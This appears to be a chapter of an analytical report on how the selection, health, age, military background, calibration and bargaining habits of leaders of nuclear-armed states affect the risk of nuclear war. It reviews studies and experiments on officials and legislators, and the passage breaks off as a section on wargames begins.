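Chance also affects who becomes a leader. *Picking Presidents*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of a book by the political scientist Gautam Mukunda, describes how the Democratic Party chose a running mate in July 1944 for Franklin Roosevelt, whose health was failing. Supporters of Vice President Henry Wallace had roused the convention, and a senator was one step from the podium, where he could have nominated Wallace, when party leaders closed the session, claiming a fire-code violation. Overnight, the leaders won delegates over to Harry Truman, who became president nine months later. Wallace criticised the Baruch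 Plan in 1946 and wanted a softer line towards Moscow, so as president he might have made Stalin a different offer.

An autocrat has to satisfy a smaller group: the officers, officials and relatives who could remove him. According to selectorate theory, which explains how leaders stay in power by the rewards they give supporters, this group will back whoever seems most likely to keep rewarding it, even though that person may be bad at handling a crisis with a foreign power. Autocracies choose their leaders in different ways. The Chinese Communist Party usually tests people in a series of provincial posts, while North Korea has passed power from father to son twice.

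### Filtered and unfiltered leaders

Mukunda's 2011 doctoral thesis, *The paths of glory*, builds a theory on such differences. A party or bureaucracy that watches candidates for many years tends to discard the unusual ones. Those who remain are so alike that it hardly matters which of them reaches the top. Mukunda calls these leaders filtered. An unfiltered leader reaches the top without this long vetting and may be very different from whoever would otherwise have had the job. If the constraints of office are also weak, such a leader can do a great deal of good or harm.

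In his case studies, Mukunda compares what leaders did with what their likely replacements would have done. Neville Chamberlain was a filtered prime minister, and Mukunda argues that the alternatives would have pursued much the same policy of appeasing Germany. When Chamberlain's preferences differed from theirs, British policy followed theirs. Abraham Lincoln and Winston Churchill, both unfiltered, made choices that others in their place would not have made. Filtering does not guarantee good decisions, because a whole political class can share the same mistake, as it did in Chamberlain's case.

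Mukunda also tested the theory on historians' rankings of American presidents. In an interview for KASU's *Decision Time*, he said he classed 19 of 40 presidents as unfiltered, compared with at most three British prime ministers since 1832. If vetting made no difference, both groups of presidents would be an average of ten places from the middle of a ranking of 40. The theory predicts that unfiltered presidents will be further from the middle, towards both the top and the bottom, and the rankings supported this very strongly.

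Rankings are a weak measure of judgement, though. Historians know how each presidency turned out, and they tend to remember presidents who led the country through a war or a depression. Voters may also be more willing to try an outsider when the country is in trouble. A crisis could therefore bring an unfiltered president to power and also give that president an extreme reputation, even if vetting had no effect. The rankings also cover whole presidencies, so a few days of crisis bargaining may have little effect on a president's rank.

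Mukunda also had to make debatable judgements. Fortune's *Does experience really count for leaders?* (2012) questions his confidence that Lincoln suffered from depression and his view that Jefferson's role in the Louisiana Purchase was minimal. Churchill is also hard to classify, because he had sat in Parliament for most of forty years and run several major departments before 1940. He counts as unfiltered only if the term includes people whom the system had thoroughly examined and rejected.

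The present leaders of the nuclear-armed states came to power by very different routes:

| Leader | Age on 5 December 2026 | Main public posts before first leading the country |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 80 | None |
| Benjamin Netanyahu | 77 | Ambassador to the UN, deputy minister, opposition leader |
| Narendra Modi | 76 | Chief minister of Gujarat for over twelve years |
| Shehbaz Sharif | 75 | Chief minister of Punjab, opposition leader |
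| Vladimir Putin | 74 | Intelligence officer, city official, head of the security service |
| Xi Jinping | 73 | Senior posts in several provinces and Shanghai, vice president |
| Andy Burnham | 56 | Member of Parliament, cabinet minister, mayor of Greater Manchester |
| Emmanuel Macron | 48 | Presidential adviser, economy minister for two years |
| Kim Jong Un | 42 to 44 (his year of birth is uncertain) | Senior party and military posts for about a year |

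Xi, Modi and Burnham are fairly clear examples of filtered leaders. Kim was unfiltered, as were Macron and Trump when each was first elected, so both groups include democrats and autocrats. The labels become somewhat less useful once leaders have been in power for years, because other governments can judge them by what they have done. This is now true of every leader in the table except Burnham.

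### When one error is final

If unfiltered leaders are more often brilliant or terrible, this variation matters little in most areas of policy. Suppose half of them raise economic growth by three percentage points and half lower it by three. Over many decades, the country will do about as well as it would under average leaders, and it can recover from the bad ones.

Nuclear risk is different because even the best leader cannot reduce it below zero. Suppose that in a serious crisis the risk of nuclear war is 1% under a competent leader, zero under a brilliant one and 10% under a terrible one. Replacing the competent leader with the brilliant one would lower the risk by one percentage point, while replacing them with the terrible one would raise it by nine.

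| Leaders | Average risk in each crisis | Chance of avoiding war in ten crises, each under a new leader |
|---|---|---|
| All competent | 1% | 90% |
| Half brilliant, half terrible | 5% | 60% |

In this example, a country that wants to survive should prefer competent but unremarkable leaders to a mix of brilliant and foolish ones. The advice changes if the usual leaders are failing. If every filtered leader ran a 20% risk, picking an unfiltered one at random would cut it to 5%. Mukunda makes a similar exception in Next Big Idea Club, where he calls filtered leaders "great bets" unless the system is completely broken. James Buchanan, whom many historians consider the worst American president, had been a congressman, senator, ambassador and secretary of state before he failed to stop the country's slide into civil war.

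Voters and party officials can seldom tell in advance whether the system is broken. No one has yet shown whether leaders with conventional careers are running the equivalent of a 1% or a 20% risk with superintelligence.

### Background and the use of force

A leader's earlier life may give some warning of how they will behave. *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2012) uses the military backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004 to examine which leaders were most likely to start wars and militarised disputes. In a militarised dispute, one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

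Earlier scholars disagreed about how military service affects leaders' willingness to use force. Some thought service makes people comfortable with force and inclined to see it as a solution. Others followed Samuel Huntington, who wrote in 1957 that "the military man rarely favors war", because soldiers know the harm it does. Horowitz and Stam suggested that both sides were partly right, since service makes force familiar but people learn the harm it does only in combat. If so, leaders who had served without seeing combat should be the most warlike, and the data supported this. Combat veterans were no more likely than others to start conflicts, except in countries where civilians had weak control of the armed forces.

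Former rebels were even more likely to start disputes. Most rebellions fail, and many of their leaders end up dead or in prison, so anyone who joins one is probably unusually willing to take risks. The few who reach high office have also seen an enormous risk succeed, which may teach them that such risks are wise. *Is the Pursuit of Nukes Driven by Leaders or Systems?*, a policy brief by Park (2023), similarly links certain personal backgrounds to decisions to pursue nuclear weapons.

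One objection is that countries with dangerous neighbours may prefer leaders with military experience, and would have more disputes whoever led them. Horowitz and Stam adjusted for this and also looked at leaders whose rise to power was closest to random, and their results held. But they could not assign military service at random, so the traits that lead people to volunteer may still explain part of the pattern.

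*Why Leaders Fight* (2015), which Horowitz and Stam wrote with Cali Ellis, extended the analysis to other parts of leaders' lives. Older leaders were somewhat more likely to start conflicts, while education had no clear effect. Jeff Carter and Charles Smith (2020) combined many such facts into a single score for hawkishness, meaning willingness to use force. They treated hawkishness as a hidden trait that each fact in a biography partly reveals, much as each answer in an exam partly reveals a student's ability. Their method also estimates how uncertain each score is. Because the scores are not based on the wars a leader started, researchers can test whether they predict those wars.

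Hawkish leaders start more disputes than dovish ones in countries that could not build a nuclear weapon quickly. In countries that could, researchers have found no such difference, perhaps because rivals and allies treat these countries with caution whoever leads them. If the same were true of countries that already have nuclear weapons, a leader's background would be a poor predictor of whether they start disputes in the most dangerous cases.

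These averages are weak evidence about any one leader. Xi served in uniform as an aide to a senior defence official around 1980 but never saw combat, while Netanyahu fought as a commando. From these facts alone, a forecaster would expect Xi to start more conflicts than Netanyahu. China under Xi has threatened Taiwan with large military exercises but has not gone to war, while Israel under Netanyahu attacked Iran in both 2025 and 2026.

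Willingness to use force is also different from bad judgement, since a threat may be wise and a concession foolish. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both seen war. In his private letter of 26 October 1962, Khrushchev told Kennedy he knew that "war ends when it has rolled through cities and villages". Their experience of war did not keep them out of the Cuban missile crisis, though it may have helped them to end it.

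### Illness among nuclear leaders

Nick Wilson, George Thomson and Matt Boyd (2025) reviewed biographical evidence on 51 dead leaders of the nine nuclear-armed states. Eight died of chronic disease while in office, and according to a University of Otago summary, five of those deaths were from heart attacks or strokes. Another 15 left office alive, possibly partly because of their health. Wilson and his colleagues think all 15 probably performed worse in office because of their conditions.

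The percentages have different denominators. The eight deaths are given as 17%, although eight out of 51 is 16%, and the 15 departures are given as 38% of those who left office alive. Both figures work if the first is out of 47 or 48 leaders and the second is out of 39 or 40. The three or four missing leaders were presumably those who died violently in office, such as John F. Kennedy, Indira Gandhi and Yitzhak Rabin. Together, the two groups make up 23 of the 51 leaders, or 45%.

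That 45% probably overstates how common serious illness is among nuclear leaders. The study includes only leaders who have died, and one who left office in good health at 55 may well still be alive. It also counts departures to which poor health only possibly contributed. And a leader who died suddenly of a heart attack may have been thinking clearly the week before.

Some of the cases were still severe. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, was so depressed that he spent his last year in office isolated at home. Ariel Sharon, a later prime minister, fell into a coma after a stroke in 2006. Sharon's illness was more serious but easier for the government to deal with, because nobody could doubt that he was unable to govern and his deputy took over at once. It is much harder to deal with a leader who is impaired but can still give orders.

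### What the public heard

Governments have often hidden a leader's illness:

| Leader | Official story | Actual condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dwight Eisenhower, 1955 | His doctor called it a digestive upset | A heart attack |
| John F. Kennedy | His aides denied that he had Addison's disease | He had it, and it is serious and chronic |
| Ronald Reagan, 1981 | His administration played down his injuries | A gunshot wound that nearly killed him |
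| Yuri Andropov, 1983 | Soviet spokesmen said he had a cold | Kidney failure |
| François Mitterrand, until 1995 | He kept his condition secret | Advanced prostate cancer |

Mitterrand's doctor concluded in late 1994 that the president could no longer carry out his duties, but Mitterrand stayed in office until his term ended the following May. The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov, who would have had to decide whether NATO's Able Archer exercise was a cover for an attack, was in hospital when it began on 7 November 1983. He missed the Revolution Day parade in Moscow that day and died three months later.

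Leaders have good reasons to keep an illness secret. Supporters of a leader who is known to be dying have less reason to stay loyal, because they will soon need favours from someone else. Foreign rivals may also see an opportunity. But secrecy keeps colleagues from knowing when they should question an order. In April 1974 Norman Kirk, the prime minister of New Zealand, was struggling to breathe and coughing up blood. He swore a local doctor to secrecy, and the official bulletin said he had flu. He died four months later.

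Secrecy also makes the evidence worse. *Mental incapacity in high office* (Smith, Bhugra and colleagues, 2025) points out that most information about politicians' mental health has emerged unofficially or after they left power, or remains uncorroborated. Joe Biden and Donald Trump have both attracted much public speculation about their mental health. Video clips and anonymous stories cannot establish a diagnosis, and people tend to believe them more readily about a politician they already dislike.

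### From illness to bad decisions

As Smith and colleagues stress, a psychiatric disorder does not in itself prevent someone from leading effectively. To show that illness harmed a leader's judgement, a researcher would have to compare that leader's decisions in sickness and in health, or compare sick leaders with healthy ones who faced similar problems. Wilson, Thomson and Boyd made neither comparison because their study was only meant to describe how common such conditions were.

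Kennedy's case shows how hard it is to establish a link between illness and poor judgement. Wilson argues that Addison's disease, back pain, steroids and amphetamines probably impaired Kennedy in 1961 and 1962, and points to the Bay of Pigs landing and his poor performance at the Vienna summit with Khrushchev. But the Cuban missile crisis happened in the same period, and in recordings of White House meetings Kennedy is attentive, flexible and often ahead of his advisers. Either his health varied a lot or it mattered less than his inexperience did in 1961.

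The University of Otago summary also says that Khrushchev's poor mental health probably contributed to the crises over Berlin and Cuba. That is possible, but Khrushchev also had ordinary strategic reasons for sending missiles to Cuba, and healthy leaders have taken bad gambles too.

The link between a leader's condition and a decision is more convincing when witnesses saw both on the same night. Robert Muldoon, another prime minister of New Zealand, was visibly drunk when he called an early election in June 1984 against the wishes of his party's leaders, and he lost it. In October 1973, Nixon's aides evidently thought it safer to act without him than to wake him. Short-lived impairment from alcohol, medicines or exhaustion may be more dangerous in a nuclear crisis than chronic disease, because it can come and go within hours and leaves little trace in medical records.

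If the leaders of the nine nuclear-armed countries were each seriously impaired in one year out of fifty, at least one of them would be impaired in about 17% of years. Most of those years would pass without a crisis, but a crisis can also cause exhaustion, drinking or a heart attack in a leader who was well when it began.

### Age

Six of the nine leaders in the earlier table are 73 or older, and the median age is 74. In the opinion column *The deadly old men who rule half the world*, Ball argues that this should worry people because the risk of dementia rises steeply towards the late seventies. On average, older people also process new information more slowly, which could matter when a leader has only minutes to decide. Yet they often keep their knowledge and vocabulary. Some 80-year-olds also think faster than some 60-year-olds, so population averages do not reveal a particular president's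 condition.

Jones and Olken found that neither a leader's age nor time in power predicted how economic growth changed after the leader died. If age made leaders worse, growth should tend to improve after an old leader's death. But they studied economic growth, and a leader's slow decline with age might do more harm in a sudden crisis than in years of economic policy.

Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam found in 2005 that leaders in general became more likely to start and escalate disputes as they got older, contrary to the common belief that young men are the most belligerent. In personalist regimes, where one ruler dominates the state, younger rulers were the more likely to do so. Older leaders may know better how to get their way by force, or they may have reached power in countries that had more disputes. The correlation with age also does not show that mental decline is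 the cause.

Age could also affect bargaining by shortening the future that a leader cares about. In Fearon's condition for a declining state to attack, lowering the weight on next year's payoff from 0.9 to 0.5 removes the reason for war in the earlier example, because the leader cares too little about what happens after the balance shifts to fight over it. Such a leader would be less tempted to start a war to stop a rival's AI project, but would also have little reason to give up an advantage today to prevent a loss of control in ten years. Many old leaders care about their reputation after death, or about their children and successors, so they may plan for a future beyond their own lifetimes.

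Wilson recommends compulsory medical and psychological examinations before leaders take office and during their terms. Smith and colleagues consider it debatable whether such schemes are practical or wise. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 leaders are seriously impaired, and an examination detects 90% of them but wrongly fails 10% of the healthy leaders. It would identify 18 impaired leaders and fail 98 healthy ones, so about five out of six leaders who failed would be fit to govern. A second, independent examination would clear most of the healthy leaders who failed the first, but in the meantime the country's rivals and the leader's own opponents would know the first result.

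## Tests and experiments with politicians and officials

A leader who passes a medical examination may still judge risks badly. Researchers can measure some parts of judgement more directly by asking politicians and officials questions with known answers, or by giving them the same choices as members of the public. These tests cover far more people than crisis histories do, and everyone who takes a given test faces the same problem.

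### How often officials are right when they feel sure

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports the largest test of calibration, a survey of 1,894 national security officials between 2015 and 2023. They were studying at the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College, the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School or the US National War College, which train people for senior posts. About three-quarters were serving military officers and the rest were civilians. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. In most classes over 90% took part, so the results do not depend on a few volunteers.

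Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. Most were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Altogether, the officials made 63,130 estimates.

When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 58% of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All 19 classes were overconfident, with no significant difference between men and women or between soldiers and civilians. Some officials answered in words instead of numbers, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

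Friedman compared the officials with two groups of people outside government. One was 775 people recruited online, who took the same survey as one of the War College classes. The other was the more than 2,000 people who made nearly a million predictions about world events in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament.

| Stated chance that a statement is true | How often it was true: officials | Online sample | Good Judgment Project |
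|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The officials did about as well as the online sample, although they worked in international security. The tournament's forecasters did much better, but they answered different questions, which may have been easier.

The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement they were given was true. To test this, Friedman asked some of them to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions, the total averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% in 244 of them. Two rival governments that each ask "Will we win?" could therefore both become too optimistic, which is one way wars start.

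One objection is that almost anyone looks overconfident on a hard quiz. If a survey uses facts that surprise people, confident answers will often be wrong, and the result will exaggerate how overconfident people are in ordinary life. The reversed questions partly address this, because a rational group's average answers to a question and its reverse should add up to about 100%, however hard the question is. Friedman also found similar overconfidence in almost any subset of the questions. The 58% figure still depends on the questions he chose, so we can't apply it directly to a general's estimate of the chance of winning a battle.

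### Scoring the answers

The usual measure of accuracy for such estimates is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the truth:

Brier score = average of (p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

Suppose an official gives a 90% chance to each of 100 statements, and 58 of them are true. Each true statement scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each false one scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average is (58 × 0.01 + 42 × 0.81) / 100, or about 0.35, where lower is better. An official who knew equally little but said 58% every time would score 0.24, and one who said 50% every time would score 0.25. The overconfident official does worse than someone who admits to knowing nothing, because squaring the errors penalises confident mistakes heavily.

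The officials scored 0.28 on average, where lower is better, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% to everything. About one in six did worse than they could have expected from picking probabilities at random. They did have some knowledge, since the statements they rated as likelier tended to be true more often. But they were far too confident in it, and 96% of them would have improved their scores by moving every answer closer to 50%.

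### Two minutes of training

At the start of some surveys, Friedman showed 689 randomly chosen officials a short text explaining that earlier classes had been overconfident and would have scored better with more cautious answers. They spent an average of two minutes reading it. They then scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who had not seen the text (lower is better). About nine-tenths of the improvement came from more cautious answers.

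This is a good result for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse than someone who answered 50% to every question. They also took the survey immediately after the training, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted a month, let alone until a crisis. This kind of caution would make a leader less likely to risk everything on a bad forecast, but it wouldn't help the leader tell true statements from false ones or make a better forecast.

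In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters randomly assigned to a longer course, an hour of online training, also became significantly more accurate than the others. Most officials never get anything similar. Every class told Friedman's team that they had never received scored feedback on their estimates before, and American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting such scores because the scores might expose analysts to too much criticism.

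### Quick answers and considered forecasts

Studies of real intelligence reports are more encouraging. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat and found that the analysts were underconfident, meaning that events they called likely happened more often than they had said. Nicholas Miller studied 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in American intelligence estimates and found that they were overconfident at first but became more accurate over time. In a third study, of 99 American forecasts, analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

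Part of the difference probably comes from how the two groups worked. Friedman's officials answered dozens of questions alone, quickly and on subjects that many of them did not follow. An intelligence analyst usually writes about one region over days or weeks, and colleagues check the draft. Analysts can also leave out questions they cannot answer, which makes their published forecasts look better. They also have reason to be cautious, because people remember confident warnings that prove false.

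Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence in many decisions, but it can also do harm. If analysts say 70% when they should say 90%, a leader may ignore a sound warning or miss a chance to make a deal.

Whether leaders resemble the quiz-takers or the analysts depends on how they make decisions. A president who takes careful estimates seriously can benefit from the analysts' calibration. But Friedman notes that senior officials often rely on intuition instead, as they did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. First impressions also tend to influence later conclusions, so an overconfident guess made early in a crisis may persist despite days of discussion.

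### Four tests of legislators

Other experiments test the choices politicians make, rather than how well calibrated their beliefs are. For *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave the same four tasks to serving legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to representative samples of citizens. The legislators answered on tablets and laptops during face-to-face interviews, so they could not have an assistant answer for them. The results below come from the *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"*.

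| Task | Legislators | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs: extend a loan programme that has lost money | 84% | 71% |
| Status quo: choose whichever economic plan is already in place | 67% | 64% |
| Framing: choose the gamble when the question mentions lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Framing: choose the gamble when the question mentions deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Discounting: average sum, in two years' time, preferred to $10 million in six months | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

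The framing task, which 154 legislators and 1,557 citizens completed, is the most relevant to a crisis. Participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened 600 people. Half read that one programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other half read the same options in terms of deaths, with either 400 people certain to die or a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The second wording made legislators about twice as likely to gamble, and its effect on citizens was nearly as large. A leader who sees a settlement as a loss may therefore take risks that they would reject if an adviser described the settlement as a gain.

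In the status quo task, 377 legislators and 4,375 citizens chose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% budget deficit and the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. Sheffer and colleagues varied which plan they described as the existing policy. If that label had made no difference, people would have chosen the existing plan about half the time. About two-thirds of both groups chose it, and the three-point gap between legislators and citizens could be due to chance.

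The largest gap between the 382 legislators and 4,415 citizens was in how they responded to sunk costs. They read about a government that had lent $500 million to small businesses and recovered only $300 million or $450 million of it. Officials wanted another $100 million and predicted that the government would recover both the new money and the missing sum. Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018), an article by two members of the research team, likens those who approved the extra money to people who sit through a terrible film because they have paid for the ticket.

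But agreeing may have been reasonable. If the missing sum was $200 million and failure would lose the whole new investment, spending another $100 million would be worthwhile when the chance of success was more than one in three. If the missing sum was $50 million, the chance would need to exceed two in three. The legislators may have trusted the officials' prediction more than citizens did, or they may have liked government programmes. Legislators who supported government intervention in the economy were somewhat more likely to agree, though even those who opposed it agreed more often than citizens did. The task therefore shows that legislators are reluctant to abandon a failing policy, but not that they reason worse than citizens.

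Legislators and citizens were almost equally patient in the discounting task. Good Authority reports that legislators were especially impatient when the question mentioned a coming election, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. About 30% of legislators gave inconsistent answers in this task, compared with half of citizens. Perhaps legislators reason more carefully, or perhaps having an interviewer in the room made them pay attention.

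### How experienced negotiators bargain

Bargaining is the skill that matters most to the argument about leaders, and it is the hardest to test because real negotiations are secret and no two are alike. Researchers have mostly used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Most people refuse very low offers, although a purely selfish player would accept anything above zero.

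*The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with 102 Americans who had an average of 21 years' experience of high-level policy or business strategy. Two-thirds had worked in government, and according to UC Merced, LeVeck's university, the group included former members of Congress and top cabinet officials. They bargained with one another over how to divide a $100 lottery prize, and 132 college students did the same among themselves. Every participant made an offer and stated the smallest share they would accept.

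Experienced policymakers offered $43 on average and demanded at least $31, while students offered $39 and demanded at least $25. The policymakers were more generous, but also more willing to get nothing than accept an unfair split. Those with the longest careers demanded the most.

This was not because they were impatient or failed to think ahead. LeVeck and colleagues measured patience by offering a choice between $100 in 30 days and a larger sum in 60, and the policymakers chose to wait more often than the students. To measure strategic thinking, the researchers asked participants to guess, for example, two-thirds of the average of everyone's guesses between 0 and 100. If the others guess at random, their average will be about 50, so a player who thinks one step ahead guesses 33. A player who expects the others to guess 33 guesses 22. The policymakers tended to think further ahead than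 the students. In both groups, patient and strategic players demanded less, which makes the policymakers' higher demands harder to explain.

Experience may teach negotiators to refuse bad offers. That can be wise for someone who will bargain again, because a reputation for accepting poor offers attracts more of them, but it is dangerous if the alternative to a poor deal is war. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, peace saved the two sides 40 in total, which left a bargaining range 40 wide. If each leader also insists on at least 31% of that saving, each needs about 42 instead of 30, and the range shrinks to about 15, leaving much less room for any other mistake.

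Serving politicians behaved somewhat differently. In *How Do Politicians Bargain* (2023), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave the game to 1,100 of them in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, using an imaginary 1,000 euros, dollars or francs. On average they offered 54%, well above the 40–43% the public typically offered in earlier studies. They demanded about 25–30%, much as ordinary people do. They may have been more generous because the money was imaginary, although earlier research has found little difference between real and hypothetical payments in this game.

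The politicians treated their own side better. They offered members or supporters of their own party 8.5 percentage points more than they offered opponents, and demanded about 7.5 points less from them. The effect was smaller between fellow politicians, but still large enough to matter:

| The other player | Average offer | Average demand | Margin between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician from the same party | 50.5% | 29.4% | 21.1 points |
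| Politician from an opposing party | 44.9% | 34.3% | 10.6 points |

Being paired with a political opponent halves the margin for agreement, even when the players are colleagues in the same parliament and the money has nothing to do with politics. A foreign adversary might reduce it further, but nobody has tested this with heads of government. The game also leaves out most of what makes crisis bargaining hard. Players know the size of the prize and what they lose if they fail to agree, they cannot bluff, and they make only one offer.

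### Do officials differ from the public?

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments that had been run on both political elites and ordinary people. Each experiment varied a detail of a question, as the framing task does, and measured how much the answers changed. Kertzer compared the two groups' reactions 162 times. The difference was statistically significant in only 19 of these comparisons, about 12%, after he corrected for the number of tests. He also found that much of the gap between elites' and citizens' opinions on foreign policy disappeared once he adjusted for demographic differences such as age and education.

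If officials react like everyone else, we can learn a good deal about leaders from experiments on students and the public. But Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, point out that two groups will also look alike if an experiment affects neither of them. After removing unsuitable comparisons, they found that only 28 of the experimental treatments had clearly affected the public and only 30 had clearly affected elites. The two groups reacted differently to 19 of those 30 (63%).

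That higher figure has its own bias, because picking the experiments in which elites reacted strongly also picks those in which chance exaggerated their reaction, and therefore the gap between them and the public. Many of the elite samples were also small, so the experiments could have missed real differences. The true share probably lies between 12% and 63%, too wide a range to justify treating officials and the public as interchangeable. These comparisons also give no reason to think that officials are generally less biased, since they could differ from the public by being more biased.

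*Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,852 foreign-policy professionals with 13,687 members of the American public, using surveys from 2004 to 2024. The professionals consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was. If they misjudge their fellow citizens, whose opinions appear in polls, they may well misjudge a foreign government that is trying to hide its intentions.

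*Elitism versus Populism* (Bram, 2025) reports five experiments with about 300 American state legislators, 900 local policymakers and 1,800 members of the public. Politicians were more committed than the public to protecting the minority's rights when asked about democratic principles in the abstract, but they were about as willing as the public to support a specific policy that would help their own party stay in power. Leaders' general statements about restraint may therefore be a poor guide to how they will act when restraint would put them at a disadvantage.

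### Can groups correct a leader's errors?

Leaders seldom decide entirely alone, so a leader's biases would matter less if advisers cancelled them out. Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested this in three large experiments on foreign-policy problems, comparing members of the public who decided alone with others who decided in groups. They looked at three biases that can make people more hawkish:

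- gambling to avoid a loss, as in the disease task
- assuming that an opponent's harmful act was deliberate
- thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it

Kennedy's advisers showed the second of these when they assumed that Moscow had ordered the attack on the U-2.

The groups were as biased as the individuals. Whether one member was in charge or everyone had an equal say made no significant difference. Diverse groups were about as biased as groups of similar people and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Wayne told the *Harvard Gazette*, in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), that groups are not "a panacea". In the same article, Kertzer suggested that Vladimir Putin might take more military risks because the invasion of Ukraine had gone badly, and that more deliberation would probably not stop him. Putin's conduct that autumn only partly fits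 this, since he eventually accepted the loss of Kherson.

If each of five advisers has an independent 30% chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question, a majority of them will be wrong only 16% of the time. If a shared bias raises each adviser's chance of being wrong to 60%, the majority will be wrong 68% of the time, so voting makes the problem worse. This suggests that groups are good at correcting mistakes that only a few members make, such as a wrong figure or a forgotten option, but bad at correcting mistakes that everyone is prone to.

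Careful procedures were associated with better results in past crises, even though groups in experiments did no better than individuals. This may be because good procedures bring in information and make people consider more options, as well as getting them to talk. The experimental groups had no intelligence service and nobody with years of experience of the opponent, as Llewellyn Thompson had of Khrushchev.

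### From officials to heads of government

Almost no head of government has taken part in such an experiment. The closest participants are the former cabinet officials in LeVeck's sample and the serving legislators in Sheffer's, so any conclusion about presidents and prime ministers has to be drawn from studies of people who worked near them or held lesser offices. Friedman's officials came from NATO members and partner countries, so they included no one from China or Russia.

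The inference to leaders is strongest where nearly everyone tested had the same fault. If 96% of officials claim too much certainty, a leader would have to be very unusual not to. The process of selecting leaders could favour such people, but it may do the opposite, because voters and parties often reward confidence. The inference is weakest for bargaining, where officials, politicians and students behaved differently from one another, and an experienced head of government might differ from all three.

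Experience should help if it comes with quick and clear feedback. LeVeck and colleagues cite studies in which professional tennis players, footballers and traders came closer than novices to theoretically optimal choices. Players and traders learn within seconds or days whether a choice worked, but leaders rarely get such feedback on a threat or a concession. Philip Tetlock has found that experts take full credit for forecasts that come true and explain away those that don't, so they can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

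Leaders facing a real decision might be more careful than people filling in a survey, and they have more help, since no legislator had staff to work on the disease problem. But there is little evidence that higher stakes improve thinking. Telling legislators that an election was near and that reporters were asking for their decision made little difference to their answers about the loan programme. The officials in Friedman's study had careers that should reward accuracy, but they were still about as overconfident as the online sample. A nuclear crisis has far higher stakes than any of these tests, but it also brings fear and exhaustion.

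The support around a leader may matter more than the leader's own ability. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025), a study of how legislators learn about policy, concludes that they cast informed votes because of legislative institutions and processes, not because they know more or learn better than the public. By the time they vote, their beliefs about a bill appear to be accurate. A leader with a week to decide may benefit from similar support, but one with ten minutes has to rely on the kind of quick judgement that Friedman measured.

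A head of government could take Friedman's survey in private and get the score at once. Suppose the leader gave 20 of the statements a 90% chance of being true. About 18 of them would be true if the leader were well calibrated, and about 12 if the leader were as overconfident as the average official. A well-calibrated leader would see 12 or fewer turn out true less than once in a thousand attempts, so even a short test could reveal serious overconfidence.

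## Wargames with experts and with AI models

In a wargame, players face an opponent who reacts to their decisions, and each side has to deal with the results of its earlier choices. A survey can measure how sure officials are of their answers, but it doesn't include this interaction.

### How a crisis game works

The designers of a wargame write a scenario and divide the players into teams, each of which plays a government or sometimes a company. In each turn the teams read a briefing, argue about what to do and give their decisions to an umpire. The umpire works out what happens, using written rules, dice or personal judgement, and the result becomes the briefing for the next turn. Afterwards the players discuss why they acted as they did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes games ranging from a set of questions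 about a scenario, which takes an hour or two, to games that can last more than a week and take a year to prepare.

A wargame, unlike a survey, can make players face the consequences of their decisions. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris played by twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all exports of computer chips to China, and the moderator ruled that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, more likely. But that link was the moderator's estimate, and another moderator might have ruled differently.

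Surveys also cover only the possibilities their authors have thought of. In a crisis game, a team can do almost anything it thinks the real government would do. According to a book excerpt published by Macmillan, Cold War games revealed dynamics that nobody had considered.

### American officials in Cold War games

Senior American officials played many such games during the Cold War. The records are easier to obtain than those of real crises, because the government has little reason to hide what people decided in an imaginary one. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied 26 games from 1958 to 1972 and found that players generally decided against launching nuclear weapons. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, a review of Pauly's work, gives the number of games in which players mentioned each reason:

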